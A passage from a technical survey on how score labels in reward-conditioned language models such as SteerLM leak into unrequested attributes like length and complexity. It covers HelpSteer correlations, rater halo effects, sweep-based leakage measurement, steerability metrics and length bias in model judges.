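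An editor who made every response helpful and changed nothing else would leave the share of long ones at 50%. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, describe this difference with notation from causal inference. Let $a$ be the attribute, $y$ the response and $z$ a *confounder*, a factor that affects both (here, who wrote the response). Selection gives

$$p(y\mid a)=\sum_z p(y\mid a,z)\,p(z\mid a),$$

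while an intervention, written $do(a)$, gives

$$p(y\mid do(a))=\sum_z p(y\mid a,z)\,p(z).$$

Selecting for an attribute also changes the mix of writers, while intervening on the attribute does not. Hu and Li give the example of a model that writes biographies of people of a requested gender. Such models tend to write about nurses and yoga teachers when the label is "female", and about architects and attorneys when it is "male", because the training biographies had that pattern.

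During training, the scores came from finished responses, so the model learned to associate each score with the other features that tend to go with it. Setting a label therefore isn't an intervention on that attribute alone, even though the user can choose any value.

Helpfulness isn't a separate part of the text, so it is also hard to define an intervention on it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) approximate one by having a language model rewrite a response to change a single attribute. They use this to estimate how strongly reward models respond to each attribute. Simply comparing the average reward of responses with and without an attribute also picks up the effects of every correlated attribute. When they varied the correlation between complexity and helpfulness in a sample of HelpSteer responses, the estimate from comparing averages changed a great deal, while the estimate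 from rewriting stayed stable.

Rewriting a response to change one attribute can also change others. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos even when told to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling. They also point out that an instruction to make a response "more helpful" is ambiguous, since it could mean adding information or only clarifying what is there. Whether two responses differ only in helpfulness therefore depends partly on how helpfulness is defined.

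### How much leakage a correlation predicts

If every attribute is measured in standard deviations from its mean, the best straight-line prediction of verbosity $V$ from helpfulness $H$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid H=h]=\rho\,h,$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. A change in requested helpfulness therefore shifts verbosity by $\rho$ times that change. With a correlation of 0.3, raising helpfulness by 2 standard deviations raises verbosity by 0.6. The formula is exact for normally distributed attributes and approximate for ratings from 0 to 4. To convert the shift to rating points, multiply $\rho$ by the ratio of the two standard deviations, $\sigma_V/\sigma_H$.

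A third attribute, complexity ($C$), makes the result depend on which labels the user sets. Take invented correlations of 0.3 between helpfulness and verbosity, 0.2 between helpfulness and complexity, and 0.5 between verbosity and complexity. If the label states only helpfulness, raising it by 2 raises complexity by 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. If the label also states verbosity, the prediction becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid H=h,V=v]=\frac{(\rho_{HC}-\rho_{HV}\rho_{VC})\,h+(\rho_{VC}-\rho_{HV}\rho_{HC})\,v}{1-\rho_{HV}^2}.$$

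With verbosity at its mean ($v=0$), the same increase in helpfulness raises complexity by only

$$\frac{0.2-0.3\times0.5}{1-0.3^2}\times 2\approx 0.11.$$

The other 0.29 came from length. Without a verbosity label, the more helpful responses are also longer by 0.6 on average, and longer responses tend to be more complex.

Holding one attribute constant while changing another can also create leakage into a third. If helpfulness and complexity were uncorrelated and the other two correlations stayed the same, raising helpfulness alone would leave complexity unchanged, but raising it with verbosity held at the mean would lower complexity by 0.33. This is because very helpful responses of average length are short for their level of helpfulness, and shorter responses tend to be simpler.

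SteerLM's label strings give a value for every rated attribute. If the labels were accurate and the model followed them exactly, raising only the helpfulness value couldn't change the response's verbosity rating. It could still change properties that have no label, such as how confident the response sounds or its exact length within one verbosity level. Any change in the other rated attributes would have to come from errors in the labels or from the model following them loosely.

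### Correlations in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets provide real correlations to use in these formulas. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues had a single 43-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of 10,459 prompts, and one annotator scored each response. After quality checks, 37,120 responses remained. *HelpSteer2* covers 10,681 prompts with two responses each, always from different sources, and at least three annotators scored every response. Each annotator rated both responses to a prompt in succession, which helps keep scores consistent. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best and dropped prompts where the helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points.

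Both datasets use the five attributes and the 0-to-4 scale from the first section, and the guidelines describe every level. For example, a verbosity of 2 means the response is of average length for its prompt, and a complexity of 2 means a person with a high school education can probably understand it. HelpSteer2's guidelines also describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating.

The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. The last two columns give the change in rating points that the formula predicts when helpfulness increases from 2 to 4 and no other labels are set.

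| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Predicted change, HelpSteer | Predicted change, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | +1.73 | +1.88 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | +1.00 | +0.51 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | +0.48 | +0.07 |

Asking for more helpfulness is therefore almost the same as asking for more correctness, which few users would mind. The predicted change in verbosity is about half a point with HelpSteer and close to zero with HelpSteer2.

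The HelpSteer2 paper suggests that coherence barely varied, so it couldn't explain much of the variation in helpfulness, and correctness mattered more. Stronger models wrote the responses, and most were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4 compared with 3.30 in HelpSteer. The paper attributes the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity to annotators being less influenced by these qualities.

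Response length may also have mattered. HelpSteer's responses averaged 497 characters and a verbosity of 1.53, below the level defined as average in the guidelines, so extra detail would often have improved them. HelpSteer2's averaged 1,493 characters and a verbosity of 2.00. If these were too long about as often as they were too short, helpfulness would peak at a medium length, and the correlation would be near zero even though length still affected helpfulness. When the correlation is low, a linear fit predicts little leakage, but a large change in one label could still affect the other attribute.

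Neither paper gives the correlations among the other four attributes, so the three-attribute formula can't be applied to this data. In HelpSteer, however, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (0.8525 squared), and Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0%. Verbosity therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness once correctness is known. This suggests that HelpSteer's annotators preferred longer responses mainly because those responses were more accurate or complete.

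These correlations are also computed across all prompts, whereas a conditioned model always responds to a particular prompt. The correlation among responses to the same prompt could be higher or lower, and could differ from prompt to prompt.

### Attributes that occur together in the data

Correlations like these can come from who wrote the responses, as in the example of the careful and hasty writers, even if the attributes are otherwise unrelated. A developer who collected responses from different people or models would get different correlations, and a model trained on that data would have different leakage between attributes.

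A prompt can also weaken the effect of a label. Suppose specialists ask most of the technical questions in a dataset and almost always get complex responses. The model can then predict complexity from the question and learn to rely less on the label. When a user asks a technical question and requests a simple response, the model may give a complex one anyway. *FAST* (2022) describes this problem in models trained with control codes, which are labels that name an attribute, and argues that it makes control less reliable when a prompt and label rarely occur together.

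The HelpSteer2 paper similarly warns that its data doesn't represent every combination of attributes equally. For example, responses that are both very helpful and very short may be rare. A model asked for one would then have few examples to imitate and might produce a more common combination instead, such as helpful and long.

### Raters who let one quality color another

Two attributes can also correlate because a rater's general impression of something influences how they judge its individual qualities. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, a term that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920.

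In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed annotators some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Switching the prompt makes a response clearly irrelevant but doesn't affect whether its facts are right or whether it contradicts itself. The annotators still reported more factual errors and more contradictions in the switched responses. The researchers suspect that annotators decided early on that a response was bad and then expected it to have other faults.

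In another experiment, the researchers instructed models to write assertively or cautiously, and compared the annotators' error counts with their own more careful counts. Annotators missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive responses.

A bias like this changes what a conditioned model writes. Suppose that true correctness and assertiveness are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that raters' correctness scores equal true correctness plus half of assertiveness. The correlation between the score and assertiveness is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.45$. Raising the correctness label by 2 standard deviations makes responses 0.89 standard deviations more assertive, which the user didn't request, and raises true correctness by 1.79 standard deviations instead of the 2 it would rise if the scores were unbiased.

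Some rating errors make attribute scores correlate without causing this kind of leakage. If a rater in a good mood scores everything a point higher, helpfulness and coherence scores rise together. But the text doesn't reflect the rater's mood, so the model can't reproduce it. Requesting a higher helpfulness score would then produce a smaller gain in helpfulness than it would without the error, and no change in coherence.

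Two ratings can be highly correlated without a halo effect, because good responses are often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) makes this point about language models that grade student essays. The study estimated halo from the correlation that remained between sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for factors such as essay quality and grader severity. An initial comparison suggested that the models might show more halo than trained human raters, but the difference disappeared when both scored the same essays on the same traits. In that comparison, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, because the estimates depend heavily on how the statistical model is set up.

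Asking a language model for several scores in one request can also entangle them. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each essay trait in a separate request, the median halo estimate fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT-4 scored several qualities of a summary in one output, its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. The earlier scores in the output could have anchored the later ones. A developer who uses a language model to label training data could therefore introduce entanglement that human ratings wouldn't have.

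HelpSteer2 shows some evidence of shared rating errors. Agreement between annotators was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If we treat this as the reliability of one rater's score, the average of three raters' scores would have a reliability of about 0.92. When the errors in two ratings are independent, the correlation between the ratings can't exceed their reliability, yet the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.943. Annotators' errors on the two attributes were therefore probably correlated. This could be a halo effect, or it could simply be that an annotator who overlooks a factual mistake rates the response too highly on both attributes.

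### Attributes that need each other

Better data and more careful raters can't remove every correlation. Covering five points takes more words than covering one. HelpSteer's definition of correctness includes covering everything the prompt asked for, so a very short response to a broad question can't get a 4 for correctness. The definitions overlap in other ways too. Repetition makes a response longer, and the guidelines count it against coherence.

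*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of toxicity and sentiment. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so a model that makes its text more toxic will usually make it more negative too. Hosking and colleagues found a less obvious link between caution and factual errors. By their own count, cautious responses contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

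How strongly two attributes depend on each other varies by prompt. One example prompt in HelpSteer2's guidelines is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same answer gets 3 and 2. But a one-word response to a request to explain how vaccines work would be useless. If a model learns that higher helpfulness labels go with longer text on average, it may add length on prompts where length makes the response worse.

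It can be hard to tell whether two attributes depend on each other or a judge only rates them as if they do. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to be concise and had another language model compare the results with ordinary replies. The judge rated the concise reply more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in only 23.2%. Shorter replies may have left out useful information, but the judge may also have rated longer replies as more expert because of their length. The researchers consider the loss of expertise a side effect, since experts can be brief.

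### Shared representations inside the model

Leakage could occur even if the training attributes were independent and the ratings were accurate, because the network may represent two attributes in overlapping ways. Researchers often describe an attribute as a direction in the network's internal activity. If the directions for two attributes meet at an angle $\theta$, moving the activity a distance $d$ along one direction also moves it

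$$d\cos\theta$$

along the other. The two attributes can change independently only if the directions are at right angles.

In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), researchers controlled the sentiment of text from diffusion language models by amplifying the internal features most closely associated with sentiment. When they added less closely associated features, some also changed how formal the text was, so they used only the top 20 in each direction.

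Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, show that models can mix attributes that people judge separately. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about a parent who abandons children at a rest stop.

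The same pattern appeared inside the network, where the correlation between the sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions reached 0.75 at one layer. Ablating the morality direction repaired the confusion, which suggests that the overlap caused it. Morality influenced the model's grammar ratings, but grammar hardly influenced its morality ratings. A correlation is symmetric, so it can't predict this asymmetry.

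The closed models in the study generally didn't confuse morality with grammar, but morality influenced some models' estimates of what objects cost, including GPT-5.4 nano's. Model size didn't predict the amount of confusion.

None of these experiments used models trained with score labels. In a conditioned model, training should correct this kind of overlap when the data contain enough examples of each combination of attributes. It can't do so for combinations that never occur in the data, so shared representations probably matter most when a user requests one of those.

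### Whether leakage made SteerLM's responses longer

In SteerLM's results on HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues' labeled model beat the unlabeled version on MT Bench and wrote responses about twice as long, averaging 1,193 characters instead of 604. This resembles leakage, but it doesn't establish that requesting helpfulness caused the extra length.

But the researchers had requested a 4 for verbosity too, as they had for every attribute except creativity, humor and toxicity. Verbosity measures length rather than quality, as *ORBIT* (2026) points out, so a 4 requests a long response. The model may have written more because the verbosity label worked as intended, because other labels leaked into length, or both. All the labels changed at once, so the comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

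Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the model with some of the labels removed, which gives better evidence.

| Labels used in training | Requested verbosity | MT Bench score | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.29 | 604 |
| Quality, creativity, humor and toxicity | None | 6.90 | 825 |
| All except verbosity | None | 7.07 | 1,022 |
| All nine | 4 | 7.54 | 1,193 |

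Without a verbosity label, the model still wrote 417 more characters than the unlabeled version, or 71% of the full difference. Some of that extra length may have come from requesting a complexity of 4, since complex responses are often longer. But with only the four labels in the second row, none of which concerns length or complexity, responses were still 37% longer than without labels.

This looks like real leakage, but the results don't show which label caused it. Each figure seems to come from one trained model's responses to MT Bench's 160 prompts, so small differences could be due to chance. Some of the extra length may also have been needed to improve the responses.

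The HelpSteer2 paper shows that a higher score doesn't always come with longer responses. It requested a verbosity and complexity of 2 because HelpSteer2's responses were already about three times as long as HelpSteer's. With training on a large set of mostly model-written conversations, SteerLM raised the MT Bench score from 7.96 to 8.17, while the mean response length fell from 1,514 to 1,444 characters.

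Training with SteerLM on Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, raised the score from 6.75 to 7.44, but it also increased response length from 676 characters to 1,001. The added length could be leakage from the helpfulness label, or it could be the result of requesting a verbosity of 2. The reward model that assigned the labels had learned its scale from HelpSteer2, where responses with an average verbosity of 2 had about 1,500 characters. Open Assistant's responses average only about 400, so a verbosity of 2 may have meant a long response for that dataset. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change only the helpfulness label.

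## How leakage is measured and how large it is

To isolate the effect of the helpfulness label, a researcher fixes every other label and runs the model on a set of prompts with helpfulness set to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model writes several responses to each prompt at each setting, and a judge scores every response on every attribute, including attributes that have no label. The researcher repeats this for each of the other labels.

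### The sweep test and the leakage matrix

For each prompt, the researcher fits a straight line to the scores on attribute $j$ as the target for attribute $i$ rises. The average slope over all $P$ prompts is

$$M_{ij}=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)\,s_{jpk}}{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2},$$

where $v_k$ is the target for the $k$-th response to prompt $p$, $\bar v$ is the average target, and $s_{jpk}$ is that response's score on attribute $j$. Together these slopes form a matrix. Here is an invented one for three labels:

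| Label raised by one point | Change in helpfulness | Change in verbosity | Change in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Verbosity | +0.05 | +0.80 | +0.15 |
| Complexity | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.60 |

The diagonal shows how well each label controls its own attribute, and the other cells show leakage. In this example, raising the helpfulness label adds 0.20 points of verbosity for every 0.50 points of helpfulness.

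Using the same prompts at every setting matters because technical questions get complex responses whatever the label. The values of the fixed labels matter too, because a sweep of helpfulness with verbosity fixed at 0 soon reaches combinations that are rare in the training data. Leakage there may differ from leakage with verbosity fixed at 2. A straight-line fit can miss an attribute that rises and then falls, which the averages for all five settings would show.

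In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a large scale. They steered three open models by adding a learned direction to the network's internal activity, rather than by using score labels. For each behavior they could steer, they tested five strengths and generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at each strength. Another language model then scored the responses from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviors.

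Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviors showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, running from terse to elaborate, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. For example, when steering made a model explain more, the model usually took more initiative too. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so elaborate responses differed from terse ones in more than word count.

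Steering behavior A often affected behavior B differently than steering B affected A. Among pairs where each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A researcher therefore has to sweep both attributes to measure the leakage between them.

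These numbers depend heavily on the language model used as the judge. A second language model agreed with it closely, but in blind ratings of 15 of the main behaviors, people reproduced its ordering on only four. Leakage may also differ in a conditioned model, because that model was trained on its labels, whereas steering changes a network's activity in ways it was not trained to handle.

### Range, calibration and consistency

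A label that barely affects its own attribute will also leak very little into others. The SteerLM toxicity label, for example, had little effect on measured toxicity. A sweep should therefore report the label's *range*, the difference between the average scores at its lowest and highest targets. *Calibration* is how closely the average score matches the target, and *consistency* is how little the score varies between responses with the same target.

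The 2024 study of attribute intensity by Zhou and colleagues, which used Elo ratings, measured calibration and consistency separately. For ten targets from 0 to 9, they set an ideal rating for each target $c$ on a straight line between a chosen minimum and maximum:

$$r_c^*=R_{\min}+\frac{c}{9}\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}).$$

The calibration error is the average distance between a target $r_c^*$ and the mean rating of the responses to it. Consistency is measured by the standard deviation of the ratings at each target, averaged over the targets. GPT-4 also checked that responses were relevant, because a model could reach the right level of formality without answering the question.

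When formality was controlled through prompts, GPT-4 was closer to the target on average than Llama 2 70B, with a calibration error of 0.73 compared with 1.21. But its individual responses were about as scattered, with a standard deviation of 1.07 compared with 1.10.

Calibration is fairly easy to improve. Zhou and colleagues got these results by testing about 20 descriptions of each attribute and choosing the best ten for each model. With a fixed scale of phrases from "extremely not" to "extremely", GPT-4's calibration error on formality rose to 1.75. A developer could also correct a conditioned model by measuring the average score each label produces. If the label 3 produces an average score of 2, the developer would use that label when a user asks for a 2. This wouldn't remove leakage, because the model would still change the same attributes together.

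### The Course Correction study

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured calibration and side effects in language models that rewrote texts. They scored each text on four attributes, using fixed rules so that errors by a judge wouldn't affect the results. They rescaled each attribute so that 0 to 1 covered the middle 95% of 8,303 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps.

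| Attribute | Measure | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | U.S. school grade, from sentence length and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Score based on the mix of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Vocabulary diversity | Average length of a passage before its words become too repetitive | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

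Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional *goal space*. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the requested point and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. The *steering error* is the distance between the request and the result, $\|z^*-\hat z\|$. Chang and colleagues split the error $e=z^*-\hat z$ into a part along the requested change $d=z^*-z_0$ and a part at right angles to it, $e_\perp$:

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{|e\cdot d|}{\|d\|^2},\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\|e_\perp\|}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}.$$

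Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the actual movement that is at right angles to the requested line. It ranges from 0, when the text moves exactly along that line, to 1, when none of the movement is along it.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.4 and a formality of 0.4. A user asks for a difficulty of 0.8 and no change in formality, but the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. The steering error is the distance between the requested and actual scores, $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}\approx0.36$. Difficulty rose by only half the requested amount, so miscalibration is 0.5. The distance between the original and the rewrite is also 0.36, and formality changed by 0.3, so orthogonality is $0.3/0.36\approx0.83$.

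The main test used 64 texts, with 32 requests for each. Every request named three of the four attributes, with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and included an instruction to change nothing else. Chang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, o1/o3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, all now old.

The larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality changed much less with size. The lowest median orthogonality was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B. That model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random.

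Orthogonality includes uneven progress on the requested attributes, so a value of 0.718 doesn't mean that 72% of the movement was leakage into an attribute the user hadn't mentioned. Suppose a user asks for increases of 0.4 in both length and formality, and the model delivers only the increase in length. No other attribute has changed, but the movement is 45 degrees away from the request, so orthogonality is 0.71. With three of the four attributes requested, uneven compliance could account for much of the median.

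The clearest sign of leakage came from requests that specified reading difficulty but not formality. When Chang and colleagues plotted how Llama 3.3 70B changed the texts, those that became harder to read generally became more formal too. This doesn't follow from how the two attributes are measured, since reading difficulty is calculated from syllables and sentence lengths, and formality from parts of speech.

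Sampling more responses lowered the steering error, but slowly. The best of four rewrites from Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single rewrite from GPT-4.1, so the smaller model could produce better rewrites than it usually did. Each further doubling of the number of samples lowered the error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. Each request named one of the two, so in this experiment orthogonality measures only leakage.

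| Model or reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The original model scores well on orthogonality partly because it changed the text so little. It copied the text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, which avoids all side effects. Training it to reduce steering error made it follow requests much better but didn't reduce leakage as a share of movement. Rewarding low orthogonality alone nearly eliminated leakage, but the model then missed its targets by more, on average, than the change requested.

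Some of the measured leakage comes from the formulas that score the text. In one example, the trained model made a news story less formal by adding filler such as "all like super angry". This lengthened the story's sentences from 23 words to 33 and raised its reading-difficulty score from grade 9.9 to 12.6, though many readers wouldn't find the new version harder.

These models followed instructions and had no trained score labels, so the sizes of their errors don't apply to conditioned models. A conditioned model trains on examples of each score, whereas these models had to infer how much "slightly" meant on an unfamiliar scale. The definitions still apply, but a conditioned model usually writes a new response instead of revising a text, so $z_0$ would be its average response to the same prompt under a reference label. The results also suggest that better calibration doesn't guarantee less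 leakage, so a developer who checks only whether the model reached the requested score could miss leakage.

### Requests that run against the data

The more positively helpfulness and verbosity are correlated, the fewer responses combine high helpfulness with very low verbosity. Suppose the two scores are normally distributed, and a user wants helpfulness at least 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and verbosity at least 1.5 below its mean. If the scores are uncorrelated, about 45 of every 10,000 responses qualify. With a correlation of 0.3, about 10 do, and with 0.6, fewer than one does.

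Chang and colleagues asked models to move reading difficulty and formality either in the same direction or in opposite directions. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when the directions matched and 0.535 when they were opposed. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models also did worse on opposed requests.

Reinforcement learning cut the gap in orthogonality between opposed and matching requests from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because the matching requests, which are easier, got worse. Their score rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score on opposed requests barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues nevertheless take the smaller gap as a sign that the model learned to control the attributes more independently.

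When two requests conflict, a model may satisfy one and drop the other. Cho and colleagues, who found that chat models seemed less expert when told to be concise, tested 12 style words. For each word, a judge compared responses requested in that style with neutral ones on all 12 styles. The researchers then asked Llama 3 for two styles at once. The table shows how often the judge preferred the styled response on each requested style, so 50% means no difference from neutral.

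| Styles requested | First quality, requested alone | First quality, both requested | Second quality, first requested alone | Second quality, both requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | 81% | 48% | 28% | 71% |
| Efficient and helpful | 53% | 39% | 29% | 95% |
| Curious and empathetic | 82% | 93% | 44% | 88% |

Adding "expert" restored expertise but removed the conciseness entirely. Curiosity and empathy didn't conflict this way, even though asking for curiosity alone had made responses slightly less empathetic. So a user can sometimes have both attributes even when there is leakage between them. These percentages measure how often responses differed, not by how much, so they can't replace the slopes from a sweep.

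### Combinations missing from training

Researchers can test unseen combinations of attributes by removing them from the training data. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, using four sets of reviews labeled by attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. For example, a model might train on positive reviews by men and negative reviews by women, then have to write a negative review by a man.

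The closest equivalent tested to a conditioned model was CTRL, which is trained on text that begins with control codes. Classifiers measured how often its text had each requested attribute.

| Combinations left out of training | Accuracy on seen combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 78.9% | 75.1% |
| Half | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| As many as possible, with each attribute still present | 77.9% | 65.9% |

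Accuracy on seen combinations hardly changed, so the growing drop on unseen ones doesn't seem to come from a general shortage of data. The figures are averages over the attributes, so the share of texts in which every attribute is correct is probably lower.

Zhong and colleagues split the attribute combinations into two halves that differed as much as possible in which attributes occurred together, then removed one half from training. When they instead split one dataset at random, CTRL's drop was close to zero. A random half still contains most pairs of attributes, so the model has usually seen something close to each test request. Developers who test only a random sample of combinations could therefore greatly underestimate the problem.

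Leaving out one combination of attributes also lowered the accuracy of general-purpose models prompted with five examples. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 40.8% and ChatGPT's from 56.6% to 49.2%. Current models may do better.

*Seen to Unseen* (2023) found a similar drop in dialogue. CTRL expressed the requested emotion 71.3% of the time for seen combinations and 67.3% for unseen ones. It produced the requested type of utterance, such as a question, 43.2% and 33.5% of the time, respectively. For utterance type, CTRL beat ordinary fine-tuning on seen combinations but did worse on unseen ones, which suggests that it had partly memorized combinations of codes.

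*PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. Its model, which received commands in ordinary language, lost little accuracy on unseen combinations of topic and length. But the researchers had only removed the length commands from examples on one topic. The model still trained on short and long texts about that topic, so only the combination of commands was new.

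Pretraining makes tests on held-out attribute combinations hard to interpret. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) points out that a pretrained model may already have seen the combinations that researchers removed from the fine-tuning data. A small drop in performance on those combinations therefore doesn't prove that the model can combine attributes it has only seen apart.

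The attributes in these benchmarks are also mostly categories that can go together. For example, any topic can appear in the past or present tense. But some prompts have no response that is both very helpful and very short, so a model could fail on them even if it had learned to combine labels perfectly.

### When the judge prefers longer responses

All these measurements depend on accurate scores. Suppose raising the helpfulness label from 2 to 4 improves true helpfulness by 0.5 points and adds 150 words. If the judge adds 0.2 points for every 100 extra words, the measured gain will be 0.8. The extra 0.3 points come from leakage into length but look like better control of helpfulness. Similarly, a judge that gives longer responses higher complexity scores would show leakage into complexity even if there were none.

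Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed a widely used correction. AlpacaEval compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, using a version of GPT-4 as the judge. To separate length from the rest, they predict the judge's preference with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{model preferred})=\operatorname{logistic}\Big(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}+\psi\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

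Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The tanh function makes each additional word count for less as the difference grows. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero in the fitted regression and recalculating the win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both responses were equally long.

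In a test of the correction, the baseline model was asked to be more concise or more verbose. Its raw win rate against its own normal responses was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. With the correction, these became 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' responses, from 0.94 to 0.98.

A researcher could use the same regression in a sweep, treating responses to a high helpfulness label as the model's and responses to a low one as the baseline's. Both the raw and corrected win rates are worth reporting, because the raw rate includes any benefit from extra length, while the corrected rate estimates what the label changed apart from length. But the correction can remove too much, because some longer responses are better because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in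 LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* therefore divides a judge's preference into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects the amount of information.

Human judges also favor longer responses. In tests of spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured this preference at 12.9% among people and 17.3% among language models. When Arena adjusted Chatbot Arena's human votes for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

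Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how biased model judges still are. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) tested five of that year's language models as judges and found a verbosity bias in all of them, although their tendency to favor a response because of its position had almost disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in each. It used only one set of instructions and one way of measuring length differences, and it warns against generalizing from the result.

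The direction of the bias can also differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. Three preferred the longer version, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the researchers cut the shorter response off partway, all five usually preferred the complete one, so a judge that penalizes padding can still reward useful detail.

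Reward models, which often supply the training labels, also differ in how length affects their judgments. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they could pick the correct solution to a math problem. An older model based on DeBERTa did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. For a newer model based on Llama 8B, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%. A language model conditioned on the older model's top scores would probably learn to write longer solutions, and one conditioned on the newer model's scores might learn to write shorter ones.

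Before running a sweep, a researcher can check a judge for length bias by adding filler to some responses and having the judge score both versions. If the padded versions get higher helpfulness scores, part of any measured gain in helpfulness may come from length.

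## How entangled attributes can be separated

Developers can try to reduce leakage between attributes by changing the training data, the scores, the labels or the network's internal activity. Only the work on labels tested a language model conditioned on several reward scores. The evidence for the other remedies comes from related systems.

### Balancing the training data

In the earlier example of the careful and hasty writers, 34% of all responses are helpful and long, 16% are helpful and short, 16% are unhelpful and long, and 34% are unhelpful and short. A developer can remove this correlation by giving each response with attributes $a$ and $b$ the training weight

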